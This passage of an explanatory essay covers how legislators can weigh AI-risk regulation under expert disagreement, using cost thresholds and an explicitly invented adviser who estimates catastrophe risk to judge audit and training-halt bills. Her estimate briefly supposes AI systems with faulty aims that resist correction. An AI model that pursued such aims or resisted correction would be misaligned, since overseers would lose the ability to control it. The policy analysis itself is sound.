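Lost benefits count as costs. If the licence also delays medicines or other products worth 4 units, its cost rises from 1 to 5, which multiplies the threshold by five. A loss of freedom is harder to quantify. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the US government once tried to limit encryption software because criminals could use it. Courts and officials eventually removed most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes right, but ask for stronger justification when a measure restricts people before any harm has occurred,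 burdens those who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

*Radical Optionality* warns that "delay carries its own risks", even though expert disagreement makes it tempting. If a disaster would be irreversible, a government that waits for proof may get it too late. For a little money, a government can prepare now to act quickly later, for example by hiring inspectors who understand the models and requiring incident reports. Narayanan and Kapoor support several such measures, including incident reports, whistleblower protection and early-warning systems, because they expect these to help whether or not AI turns out to be as dangerous as others fear. A legislator can therefore find measures that both camps accept without deciding which camp is right.

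### Recording the disagreement

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review that Bengio chairs, separates what the evidence supports now from what experts dispute about the future. According to Axios, the report found that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. The report describes expert opinion about the future as divided, and it doesn't pool those opinions into one probability of losing control of AI.

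Presenting the two camps' estimates separately, rather than averaging them, can help readers notice where the camps' policies conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that wide access to AI models makes society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could release something uncontrollable if it isn't. Someone who averages the estimates gets a moderate risk and may conclude that a moderate restriction is sensible, although each camp might think it does more harm than good.

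The phrase "experts disagree" can describe an even split or three dissenters in a hundred, and it gives a legislator no number to compare with a threshold. A useful record would show roughly how many relevant experts hold each view, what range of probabilities they give, and which observation would change their minds. It could also include the averages and the formula used to calculate them.

### An illustration: one adviser, two bills

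The adviser in this example and her numbers are invented. She is a lawyer who works for a legislature and has two bills to assess. One would require outside audits of the most powerful AI models. California's governor signed bills in September 2026 that set up a framework for independent checks and a registry of auditors, according to the L.A. Times. The other bill, much like Senator Bernie Sanders's federal bill, would stop the training of more capable models until a regulator has written safety rules.

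She has read that experts give AI a 10% chance of killing everyone. She sets that figure aside because the survey question behind it had no deadline and also covered disempowerment. She wants to know how likely extinction or permanent disempowerment is by 2050 if the law doesn't change.

| Step | What she does | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Split the question | Asks people who know each part, and multiplies capability 80%, faulty aims 50%, failed correction 30%, ability to do the harm 50% and failed response 40% | 2.4% |
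| Look for common causes | Careless developers would make several parts go wrong together, so she raises failed correction to 45% and failed response to 60% | 5.4% |
| Read the surveys | Finds researchers spread so widely that they give no reason to move | 5.4% |
| Check track records | Experts have underestimated AI progress, so she raises capability to 90% | 6.1% |
| Check independence | Two of her three advisers on aims are colleagues with the same sources. She counts them as one, and faulty aims falls to 45% | 5.5% |
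| Study one mechanism | An argument about training convinces her. Knowing how easily that happens, she multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and faulty aims rises to 55% | 6.7% |

As a cross-check, she asks four other people to estimate the whole risk. They say 0.5%, 2%, 3% and 30%. The median is 2.5%, the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.3%, and the mean is 8.9%.

To assess the bills, she then puts the loss at 1,000 units. She guesses that audits would cost 1 unit and remove a tenth of the risk, so they are worthwhile if the risk is above 1%. A halt might remove half the risk but cost 50 units, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10%. Every estimate in her table lies between 1% and 10%, as do all three averages, so she recommends the audits and advises against the halt.

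Looking for common causes more than doubled her estimate, and the choice of average changed the cross-check by a factor of 3.6, but neither changed her advice. Her advice on the audits would change if they removed only a hundredth of the risk, because their threshold would then be 10% and they would fail, as the halt does. She had spent only about ten minutes on how well audits work, compared with three weeks on the probability. Her advice on the halt is also less secure than it looks. If the halt cost 40 units, its threshold would be 8%, which the mean would exceed but the other two averages would not.

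So she spends her last week asking people who have audited banks and aircraft makers how often they found a serious fault that the company had missed or hidden. In her memo, she gives the averages and the two thresholds. She also tells the legislators that one person she consulted puts the risk at 0.5%, too low to justify the audits at that price, and another at 30%, which would justify the halt.
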